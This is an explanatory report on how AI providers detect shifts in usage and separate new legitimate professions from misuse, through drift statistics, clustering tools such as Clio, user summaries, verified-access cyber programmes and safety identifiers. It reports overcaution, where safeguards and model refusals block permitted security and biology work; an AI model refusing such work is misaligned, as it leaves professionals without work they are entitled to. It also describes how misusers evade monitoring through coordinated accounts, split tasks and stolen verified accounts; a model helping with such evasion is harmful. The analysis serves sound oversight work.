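Embedding distances are also hard to interpret because they have no natural unit. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) addresses this for web text used to train models by comparing drift over the years with the distance between two separate collections. A provider could compare this month's drift with the distance between two random halves of last month's traffic. The choice of measure matters too. Seegmiller and Preum found shifts with MAUVE that barely registered in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Prompt embeddings will miss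 a change in behaviour that doesn't alter the wording, such as customers running twenty sessions in parallel.

Detector scores, which OWAD uses, are easy to compare because the provider already has them. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, convert each score into a probability that the traffic is normal, make histograms for the old and new data, and measure the gap between them. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the gap. It pools both samples, splits them at random many times, and recomputes the gap each time. If few random splits produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. This approach misses new use that scores like old use. Such use won't cause extra false positives, but it could be misuse that the detector doesn't recognise.

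Flag rates by segment are closest to what users experience. But a rate can rise because of more misuse, more false positives or a stricter classifier, and it doesn't measure unflagged misuse.

### Comparing an old sample with a new one

Banks use the population stability index to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. If q is a category's old share and p its new share, the index is a sum over all categories:

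PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider divides its sessions into ordinary chat, coding help and agent runs.

| Category | Old share | New share | p − q | ln(p/q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 60% | −0.20 | −0.288 | 0.058 |
| Coding | 15% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.288 | 0.014 |
| Agent runs | 5% | 20% | 0.15 | 1.386 | 0.208 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.280 |

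Chat's share changed by more percentage points, but agent runs account for about three quarters of the total because their share quadrupled and the logarithm depends on proportional change.

By custom, an index above 0.25 calls for action, so this shift would set off an alarm. The basis for that number is very weak. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces it to an example that Lewis gave in 1994, in which a value below 0.10 needed no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 called for investigation, and a value above 0.25 might mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not connect these levels to sample size or to any defined amount of change. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, similarly objects that people use the levels without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed shifts.

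Potgieter and colleagues simulated the index with ten equal categories and a sample of 50. It passed 0.25 in about 24% of trials even though nothing had changed. With a sample of 500 and a real shift of 0.1 on the index, it passed 0.25 in 0.03% of trials. They count both results as failures, but an alarm set at 0.25 shouldn't respond to a shift of 0.1. It is more important to decide whether a shift of that size matters.

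Shifts below 0.25 can matter a lot for an AI provider. In the earlier example, agentic use grew from 1% to 10% of sessions and raised false positives by about three quarters, yet the index is only about 0.22. A provider that followed the custom would investigate this shift but not treat it as serious.

The index also has no finite value when a category had no sessions in the old sample, as is the case for a new use. Microsoft instead uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each sample with the average of the two and always lies between 0 and 1. Levit and colleagues then divide this distance by the average distance after random reshuffling of the shares and subtract the result from 1. By that method, the invented shift above scores about 0.51, in the middle of the band they label "average", although the same change would count as significant under a bank's rule of thumb.

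The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is for quantities with an order, such as session length or a detector's score. For each value z, it takes the proportion of old sessions at or below z and the proportion of new sessions at or below z. Its statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 90% of old sessions made at most 20 tool calls and only 75% of new ones do, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is at least 0.15. With 1,000 sessions in each sample, a gap of about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 5% of comparisons.

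An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so a provider would have to run this test on each one. The usual safeguard against chance alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. But separate tests miss any change that only affects correlations between dimensions (*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, 2023). For example, the shares of Hindi sessions and biology sessions might both stay the same while Hindi speakers start asking about biology for the first time.

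Maximum mean discrepancy can detect that sort of change because it compares whole embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function k that is close to 1 for two very similar sessions and close to 0 for two very different ones. If x stands for old sessions and y for new ones, then

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The first two terms measure how similar sessions are within each sample, and the last measures similarity across the samples. If nothing has changed, the result is close to zero. A permutation test gives the significance level. The main drawback is that the computer has to compare every pair of sessions, and two samples of 10,000 already make about 200 million pairs. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) applies both this method and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to text. *DetAIL* (2022) cites experiments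 in which drift detectors worked better on shorter embeddings.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the best-known comparison of these approaches in *Failing Loudly*. They took two standard sets of images, handwritten digits and small photographs, and altered the test images by adding noise, rotating them, making changes designed to fool a classifier, or removing some images of one class. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and the detectors received between 10 and 10,000 images. They tried several ways of condensing each image into fewer numbers, then tested for a shift with either a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number, using the Bonferroni correction, or a single test of maximum mean discrepancy on all the numbers together.

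The best method overall was to train an ordinary image classifier and run a separate test on the probability it gives each class. This detected 47% of shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000, compared with 36% and 72% for separate tests on the raw pixels. It did less well when only a tenth of the images were altered, detecting 54% of shifts from 1,000 images and 66% from 10,000. Removing images of one class, the closest equivalent to a change in the mix of uses, was among the hardest shifts to detect.

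This is encouraging for providers, who already run classifiers on their traffic. But Rabanser and colleagues mostly used images and left language to later work. Their classifiers also gave ten probabilities per image, whereas a policy classifier may give only a single harm score, which contains much less information about the kind of session.

### Watching a stream

Comparing two samples requires someone to choose which periods to compare. Stream methods instead update with every new measurement. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes the three stream methods most relevant here.

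The Page-Hinkley test accumulates small departures from the average. At each step it takes the new value x, subtracts the average so far and a tolerance δ, and adds the result to a running total m. It raises an alarm when m exceeds its lowest past value by more than a threshold λ:

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ), with an alarm when m_T − min(m_1, …, m_T) > λ

Suppose agent runs have made up 5% of sessions for months, with δ at 0.5 percentage points and λ at 5 points. If the share rises to 7% and stays there, each day adds nearly 1.5 points to the running total, and the alarm goes off on the fourth day. A single day at 9% adds less than 4 points, and if the share then returns to 5%, the total falls by at least half a point a day. This version detects only increases, so a provider would need a mirrored version to detect decreases.

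The drift detection method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues describe under the name statistical process control, monitors a classifier's error rate. After i decisions with an error rate of p, the standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)/i). DDM stores p and σ from the point where their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when the current p + σ reaches the stored p plus twice the stored σ, and declares drift when it reaches the stored p plus three times the stored σ. If a classifier has a 2% error rate over 10,000 decisions and the rate on new sessions jumps to 5%, DDM will declare drift after about 1,000 more decisions.

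Each of those decisions needs a true label, so someone has to establish whether the classifier was right about every session, including those it let through. A provider that reviews only flagged sessions could use DDM to track the share of flags that are wrong, but it wouldn't learn about misuse that the classifier had started to miss.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, frees the user from guessing how quickly things change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed keeping a window of recent measurements that grows while use is stable and shrinks when it changes. Each measurement has to lie between 0 and 1. After each new one, ADWIN considers the ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ measurements and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold ε, it drops the oldest data and checks again.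 With n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, the threshold is

ε = √( (1/2m) ln(4n/δ) )

A smaller δ means fewer false alarms. (The survey by Gama and colleagues gives an m twice as large, which lowers the threshold by about 30%.) The data that remain in the window can serve as the current estimate of normal use.

This threshold is too cautious for rare events. Suppose each session counts as 1 if the system flags it and 0 otherwise, and δ is 0.002. With a million sessions on each side of the cut, ε is about 0.47 percentage points, so the flag rate could double from 0.4% to 0.8% without triggering a cut. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a version that accounts for the observed variance and would need a gap of only about 0.07 points.

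| Method | What it compares or watches | Needs true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | Category shares | No |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | One number per session | No |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Whole embeddings | No |
| Page-Hinkley | Any measurement over time | Only if it watches errors |
| DDM | Whether each decision was right | Yes |
| ADWIN | Any measurement between known limits | Only if it watches errors |

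Methods without labels can only detect changes in P(x), the mix of sessions, and not in P(y|x), the correct judgement of them.

### A case from the 2020 pandemic

Lockdowns in spring 2020 abruptly changed how people shopped, paid and borrowed, a difficulty for any fraud detector or credit model based on earlier habits. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, studied the effect in loan applications. They computed a weekly stability index for the number of credit inquiries per applicant, compared with a ten-week reference period.

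The index rose sharply in April 2020 and stayed moderately high from May onwards. Burakov and Sudjianto treat the later rise as real drift but the larger April spike as noise, because applications had fallen to as few as 82 in a week and the spike's confidence band was very wide. They used a 10% sample of the applications, so some of the April uncertainty came from the sampling and not from the lockdown.

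They recommend acting only when the confidence band is clear of zero, which is too lenient. The index can't be negative, so chance always pushes it upwards, and their formula for the band doesn't allow for this. With ten categories, the band would be clear of zero in about nine comparisons out of ten even when nothing had changed. The better evidence for real drift is that the index stayed high week after week.

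### False alarms and missed shifts

Unlike the lender with 82 applications, AI providers usually have so much data that tests detect differences too small to matter. With 10 million sessions in each sample, a gap of 0.06 percentage points is significant under the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and almost any two days will differ by that much. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the official training and test images of the handwritten digits, which should have been alike, partly because the sixes in the training images leaned slightly further to the right. The difference was far larger than chance would explain, but it did not harm the classifier.

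A provider can avoid such alarms by deciding in advance how much change it will tolerate. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any category has moved by more than a chosen amount, such as five percentage points, instead of whether any has moved. Their method requires the tolerance to be no larger than the smallest category's old share. A provider with a category holding 0.1% of sessions would have to set a tolerance of at most 0.1 percentage points for every category or merge that category into a larger one.

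Dividing traffic into segments creates more opportunities for false alarms. Fifty languages and twenty professions make 1,000 segments, so tests at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms in every round. The Bonferroni correction would remove nearly all of them, but then only very large changes in small segments would be detected. Analysts could instead act only on alarms that recur in the next week's data, which would leave two or three false alarms if the weeks are independent.

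Without segments, growth in small communities is hard to see in the totals. Suppose pharmacists grow from 0.01% of sessions to 0.1%. At 10 million sessions a day, that is a rise from 1,000 sessions to 10,000, but it adds only about 0.002 to the stability index. The provider could track pharmacists separately if it had thought of them beforehand. To find groups nobody has thought of, it could use a method from Rabanser and colleagues, who train a classifier to tell old data from new and then look at the examples it most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments the method performed badly with 100 examples or fewer, but a large provider rarely has so few.

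A single customer's heavy usage can look like a change in everyone's habits. The later part of WildChat contains huge spikes in daily conversations, which Hicke and Tomlinson traced to prompts that reused identical templates for tasks such as translation, so they left out everything from September 2024 onwards. Counting accounts as well as sessions would help a provider recognise such a spike, unless the customer had spread the work over many accounts.

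New model releases are harder to handle because they can change users' behaviour overnight, and the provider often changes its own safeguards at the same time. For example, a comparison of flag rates before and after Fable 5's return in July 2026 would mix the effect of its new cybersecurity classifier with any change in what programmers were doing. To separate them, Anthropic could run the new classifier on June's sessions while they are still stored, or run the old one silently on July's traffic.

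### Why a detected shift does not settle legitimacy

If agent runs rise from 5% of sessions to 20%, the stability index is the same whether the new sessions come from programmers or from fraudulent accounts copying the model. Like the other tests, it shows that use has changed, and sometimes where, but not whether the provider should accept the change.

The size of a shift also doesn't reliably predict its consequences. Seegmiller and Preum trained models on one set of prompts and compared their answers with those of models trained on prompts like the ones in the test. Models trained on older prompts lost 44% of the comparisons. Models trained on prompts from a different group of users lost nearly 90%, even though the shift measured by MAUVE was smaller between user groups than over time. This may be partly because the models in the comparison over time shared much of their training data.

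Rabanser and colleagues found a way to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. They label the examples that look most clearly new and check whether the original classifier gets them right, so only one in hundreds or thousands of examples needs a label. But they call a shift harmful if it makes the classifier less accurate, and their method assumes that someone can supply the correct labels. That is easy for handwritten digits, but to label a new kind of agent session, someone first has to decide whether it is legitimate.

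## Telling a new legitimate use from misuse

An anomaly detector can flag a new legitimate use as readily as an attack. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, call this problem drift-anomaly ambiguity. While habits are changing, behaviour mixes old and new and fits neither well, and a recurring anomaly can look like the start of a new habit. A provider therefore needs other evidence, which it can get by waiting to see whether the behaviour lasts, having people read samples of similar sessions, or finding out who the users are.

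### Waiting to see whether a pattern lasts

Park and colleagues' system, AnDri, accepts a change as normal if the new behaviour is frequent and coherent enough over a recent period. It works on measurements over time, such as hourly traffic on a motorway, which it cuts into short stretches. It stores a set of normal patterns, each the average of a cluster of similar stretches, and gives every pattern two thresholds. The first, τ, is the largest distance at which a stretch still fully matches the pattern. AnDri sets it at the average distance within the cluster plus three standard deviations. A stretch at distance d then gets a membership score φ:

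φ = 1 if d ≤ τ, otherwise φ = e^(−η(d − τ))

Here η controls how quickly membership falls as the distance grows. A pattern counts as active if its average membership over the recent window reaches the second threshold, ν.

AnDri scores each new stretch of data by its distance from the nearest active pattern. Inactive patterns stay in memory and become active again when the behaviour returns, which would suit recurrent drift such as questions before an election. A brief anomaly may resemble an inactive pattern, but it barely raises the average over the window, so the pattern stays inactive and the anomaly still gets a high score.

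When no pattern is active, AnDri searches the window for a new one. It clusters the recent stretches, merging only those that are close in time, and discards any cluster below a minimum size, by default 1% of the data. Any remaining cluster that is unlike every stored pattern becomes a new normal pattern. If AnDri monitored one customer's account, a strange overnight job would remain an anomaly if it ran only once, but could become normal if it ran every night for a month.

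The first stretches of a new pattern still look anomalous, because the pattern takes time to become active. AnDri can avoid some of these false positives by waiting for a few more stretches before it reports an anomaly. For an AI provider, the same delay would let real misuse continue longer before it was reported.

Park and colleagues compared AnDri with six other methods that process data as it arrives. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal stretch. Peak F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, at the threshold that gives the best result.

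| Data | AnDri's AUC | Best rival's AUC | AnDri's peak F1 | Best rival's peak F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Motorway traffic | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Cloud server and traffic streams | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Air temperature | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Servers with many measurements | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Simulated system with many measurements | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

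AnDri did best on single measurements, and during periods of drift it caught about as many anomalies as its rival SAND with a false positive rate 76% lower on average. It did worse on peak F1 when it had to combine many measurements, as an AI provider would. The absolute results are also modest, since a peak F1 of 0.29 could mean that about seven in ten alarms are false and that the system misses seven in ten anomalies, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight. Anomalies made up about 2.5% of the rainfall data, and misuse of an AI model is probably much rarer.

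None of these tests used AI traffic, and AnDri's trigger for finding new patterns would work badly for an AI provider, which serves millions of customers at once rather than one flow of traffic at a time like a road. If biologists start running agents overnight while everyone else carries on chatting, the old patterns stay active, so AnDri never searches for a new one. Park and colleagues suggest other triggers, such as a long run of high scores, which would suit a provider better. The minimum cluster size is also hard to set. A smaller minimum led AnDri to accept short bursts of abnormal rain at one weather station as normal, while a larger one makes it treat short-lived normal patterns as anomalies. If a provider set the minimum at 1% of all traffic, pharmacists' use, at 0.1% of sessions, would never count as a normal pattern.

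Misuse can persist too, which is a more serious problem. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators removed the accounts after concluding that they were coordinated, which was against the rules. Another group of accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. AnDri's criteria would favour both groups because their behaviour was frequent and very consistent. Pharmacists each phrase their questions differently, so a script that fills in a template will often form a tighter cluster than a new profession does.

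Persistence is still useful for deciding what to investigate, because it filters out one-off oddities. It just isn't evidence of good intent.

### Grouping conversations and reviewing the groups

Anthropic found those networks with Clio, a system that groups similar conversations so analysts can study the groups instead of reading millions of chats. Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary software counts the turns, and a language model writes a short description of the topic or task. Clio then turns one such description per conversation into an embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means. This algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

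Next, a model reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Clio can produce thousands of clusters, so it arranges them in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to narrow ones such as cancer immunology research. Analysts can view the hierarchy as a tree or a map and colour clusters by size, growth or safety classifier score. A fast-growing cluster with an unfamiliar title would be a good place to look for a new use.

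In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, the test conversations came from a neat list of categories, which real conversations often don't fit. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at that price a provider with 10 million conversations a day could group all of them for about $4,900 a day.

For general research, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations and removes any summary that contains private information. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit of summaries, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. They need to do this to discover that forty apparently separate customers are one operation.

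Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each one a concern score from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

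The disagreements between flags and concern were more useful than the correlation. Clusters with many flags but low concern were likely false positives, such as requests for help with résumés. The classifiers may have reacted to the personal details in them, because Anthropic bans the use of Claude to target or track people. They also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security or networking, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, which mention weapons and damage. Clusters with high concern but few flags suggested false negatives. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

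These figures describe the classifiers of 2024, not those on current models, although one of the June 2026 bug reports about Fable 5 again concerned a résumé, which belonged to a security architect. The method also has a lasting weakness, because it can reveal an error only if the model and the classifier disagree. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's concern score as the truth after it proved highly reliable in tests. But if both systems mistook automated laboratory work for weapons research, the cluster would have a high concern score and a high flag rate, just like a cluster of real misuse. A new profession is especially likely to cause such a shared mistake, since both systems have had few examples of it.

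Anthropic therefore does not punish accounts automatically on the basis of Clio's clusters. Designated staff investigate suspicious clusters and can read the underlying conversations. In October 2024, Anthropic launched a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. It had tested the feature before launch but did not expect to have thought of every risk. It used the clusters to learn what harms were occurring, adjust the safeguards and act against some accounts. Anthropic also ran Clio in the months before that year's US elections and found harmless uses, such as help with academic data analysis, along with campaign work that its rules prohibited.

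Clio is poorly suited to rare behaviour. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so the first few conversations from people in a new profession may end up in a larger cluster with a misleading title. A single case of extreme misuse can be hidden in the same way. Clio also can't establish intent, particularly if someone spreads a task over several AI models and shows each provider only a harmless part.

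Anthropic also looks closely at individual users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a customer who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The customer might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Reviewers can't tell which from one request, so they also get a report that a model compiles from summaries of that user's interactions, with citations to specific ones. If a reviewer thinks the report indicates a possible violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others, which should reveal whether the cited examples were badly chosen.

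Staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues had no comparable figures for the reports on users, which are harder to check because they contain more inference. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions did not specifically cover them. But the researchers designed it to find unexpected harm, so it may be less good at recognising unexpected legitimate work.

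Anthropic's investigations in 2026 use a wider range of evidence. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Human investigators then study what the user was doing and how, and try to identify who is responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Because these cases are all confirmed misuse, they can't show how often investigators looked into an unusual pattern and found that the customer was legitimate.

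A provider doesn't need access to individual accounts to discover a new use. *Urania* (2025) proposes a way to summarise AI conversations with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that removing any one conversation would barely change the results. From these summaries, a provider could learn that pharmacists had started using its model, and no individual pharmacist would be exposed, though the method would tend to hide very small groups. The guarantee covers single conversations, and extending it to everything one person has written remains an open problem. The method would also be of little use against coordinated accounts, because investigators have to know which accounts belong together.

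### Checking who the user is

Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell legitimate work from misuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The person may want to repair the code or to attack someone who runs it. On February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced an access programme to let people who had established their identity and trustworthiness do more security work with fewer interruptions. Researchers who needed still more capable or permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

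By the middle of the year, OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* listed three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model for authorised attacks such as penetration tests. In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, which it calls Daybreak, into two tiers named Blue and Red.

Looser filters don't always help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and offered only in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. For these requests, verified status was useful only together with a different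 model. Blue is mainly for defensive work, though, so the test is weak evidence of how well it serves most defenders.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which began as a single level of access for people whose legitimate work the safeguards had blocked. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers on October 6. The post acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work by design, so for many professionals verification is now the main way to do that work with Claude.

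| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations |
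| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government |

The case for verification is partly statistical. The odds that a flagged request is misuse depend on how common misuse is among the people who make such requests:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of misuse flagged ÷ share of legitimate use flagged)

In an invented example, a classifier flags 90% of attackers' requests for exploits and 30% of legitimate testers' requests. A flag therefore triples the odds that the requester is an attacker. If one in 20 unverified people who ask for exploits is an attacker, a flag is correct about 14% of the time, and blocking every flagged request stops about six testers for each attacker. If only one in 2,000 verified people is an attacker, the same policy stops more than 600 testers for each attacker. The provider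 can therefore justify looser safeguards for the verified group, even though the requests are identical.

This works only if attackers rarely get into the verified group. They could pass the checks with a plausible story or steal an approved account, which is more useful to them than an ordinary one. OpenAI says individuals who want Blue access therefore need a physical security key as well as an identity check. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys in its Defense tier. Both companies still prohibit malicious work by approved users, because knowing who someone is doesn't show what they will do next.

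The first drawback is a loss of privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for access. Anthropic normally requires data retention for everyone who joins, and a tester's records may reveal unfixed security holes in a client's systems. Anthropic's original form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from keeping their data. Organisations with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can now take part without retention when they work on their own systems. Anthropic is also introducing a system in which customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. As with OpenAI's similar scheme, better confidentiality means the provider learns less about new kinds of legitimate work.

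Delay affects some applicants far more than others. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the blogger van de Meer (2026) describes a session that a classifier flagged and a weaker model took over. According to the notice, the safeguards could flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. Van de Meer went through the verification process the same day. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reported an approval within three hours and had the impression that approval depended on public work tied to an organisation. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand is making Red Team decisions take longer. It sets no target for Specialized Access.

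Verification helps a legitimate profession only once someone has built a programme for it, and biologists have waited longer for theirs. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development while the company and the US government built an access programme. In September, three months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the first participants had joined and that wider enrolment would open soon.

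People without recognised credentials have the hardest time getting access. Individuals can't apply for the higher tier of either programme, and OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. An independent researcher can pass every available check and still face the same safeguards on those models. Anthropic lets a penetration-testing firm qualify with evidence such as a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. Without such evidence, a small firm's requirements include a business registration at least a year old, two testers with security certificates and proof of recent work. A competent tester who has just started a one-person business might not qualify either way.

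Other users don't regard themselves as security professionals. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a software engineer who asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in the engineer's own project. Claude found one that needed a one-line repair, but the safeguards stopped the work and Claude pointed to the verification programme. The engineer finished with an open-weight model, GLM 5.3. Anthropic's rules explicitly permit security research on one's own systems, and according to its help page, reviewing code doesn't require verification. This is one person's account, and it doesn't name the Claude model involved. But it shows how a provider can stop seeing a legitimate use, because any further work of that kind will appear in someone else's logs.

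Cybersecurity has certificates, registers of vulnerabilities and established firms, while a new profession has none of these. A provider can use verification to confirm that an unfamiliar request comes from a member of a profession it already recognises, but not to decide which new professions to recognise.

### Separating one user from another

Many people use AI models through another company's product, so the provider may see thousands of them as a single customer. To separate them, the company can send a safety identifier, a stable code for each user, with every request. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises companies to make this code by hashing a username or email address. Hashing turns the same input into the same string of characters each time, without openly revealing the input. The provider can then follow one person's requests without knowing who that person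 is.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can temporarily lose access after suspicious activity if it doesn't send user identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The restriction normally lasts up to seven days, although a customer can ask OpenAI to lift it sooner.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, written for developers who use several models through Vercel's service, lists Anthropic and Meta alongside OpenAI as providers that accept similar codes. OpenRouter's *User tracking* similarly warns that requests sent through OpenRouter without an identifier share one identity for the whole account, so a block caused by one user can affect everyone on that account.

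Identifiers also help distinguish a new use from misuse. If a company's traffic suddenly includes many questions about toxic chemicals, the provider can check whether they come from one person or from 300. Three hundred users would be more consistent with a new group of customers, such as pharmacists, than with one persistent attacker. But the company assigns the identifiers, so this evidence is only as reliable as the company's control over new accounts. A banned user can return under another address, and a dishonest reseller could invent any number of users.

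OpenAI recommends user identifiers but doesn't require them. Each of its interfaces handles them separately, so a company that sends one with text requests has to send it again with image requests. If the company forgets, OpenAI gets an incomplete view of that user's work.

### Separate baselines for separate groups

Once a provider can tell groups of users apart, it can give each group its own baseline of statistics for normal use. Park and colleagues illustrate the reason with heart recordings. A fast heartbeat is normal in someone running but may be a warning sign in someone standing still. They also point out that behaviour can be common for a short time or in one place but rare overall, like heavy summer rain in a year-long record.

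A shared baseline can cause both kinds of error at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of sessions are chats, which average 3 tool calls with a standard deviation of 3. The other 10% are agent runs, which average 200 with a standard deviation of 60. All sessions together average about 23 tool calls, with a standard deviation of about 62. The provider flags any session more than three standard deviations above the combined average.

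| Session | Distance from shared average | Distance from its own segment's average |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run with 260 tool calls | 3.8 standard deviations | 1 standard deviation |
| Chat with 60 tool calls | 0.6 standard deviations | 19 standard deviations |

The shared baseline flags an ordinary agent run and ignores a very strange chat. Separate baselines correct both mistakes.

The provider still has to decide which segment a session belongs to. If it judges by behaviour, an attacker can imitate the segment with the loosest limits. Verified access makes imitation harder, especially where customers keep approved work separate from their other work. Anthropic advises organisations to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account, and OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until a user or administrator turns it on. Either arrangement should produce a record of what verified defenders do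 with less unrelated activity mixed in.

A segment also shouldn't get its own baseline just because its members resemble one another. Each account in a distillation campaign would look normal compared with the others. Someone has to judge the group legitimate before using its habits as the standard for its members.

Every division leaves less data for each baseline. If the system flagged 1% of the 10,000 daily pharmacist sessions in the earlier example, and those sessions were spread evenly over 50 languages, each language would have 200 sessions and about two flags a day. Even if the true rate stayed the same, a given language would have no flags on about one day in seven, and four or five on some other days. A provider could hardly tell from one day's data whether Hindi-speaking pharmacists were having more trouble than others. It could combine several weeks of data, but it would then be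 slower to notice a change.

Rare values are even harder to estimate. Suppose a provider wants to set a threshold that only one normal session in 1,000 should exceed. In a segment of 200 sessions, the provider has probably never observed a normal session that extreme, so it has to estimate the threshold without one. A few coordinated accounts could also make up a large part of such a small segment and shift its average.

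Statisticians often deal with thin data by partial pooling, which combines a segment's own figure with the overall one. A simple version is

estimate = (n × segment rate + k × overall rate) / (n + k)

where n is the number of sessions in the segment and k sets how much weight the overall rate gets. With k at 1,000, an overall flag rate of 1% and a segment rate of 5%, a segment with 10,000 sessions gets an estimate of 4.6%. A segment with 200 sessions gets 1.7%, even though its users may really be seeing flags in one session out of twenty. Pooling prevents the provider from overreacting to a handful of sessions, but it also means that a new profession is judged mainly by everyone else's habits while it is still small.

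## Updating the reference set without losing what it knew

To judge a new profession by its own habits, a provider has to add the profession's sessions to the reference set. This update can fail in two opposite ways. The old data may outweigh the new, so that the detector keeps flagging legitimate newcomers. Or the detector may learn the new use but start to misjudge sessions it used to get right, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most methods also need people to check new sessions by hand, and the number they can check, called the label budget, is tiny compared with the traffic.

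### Five ways to update

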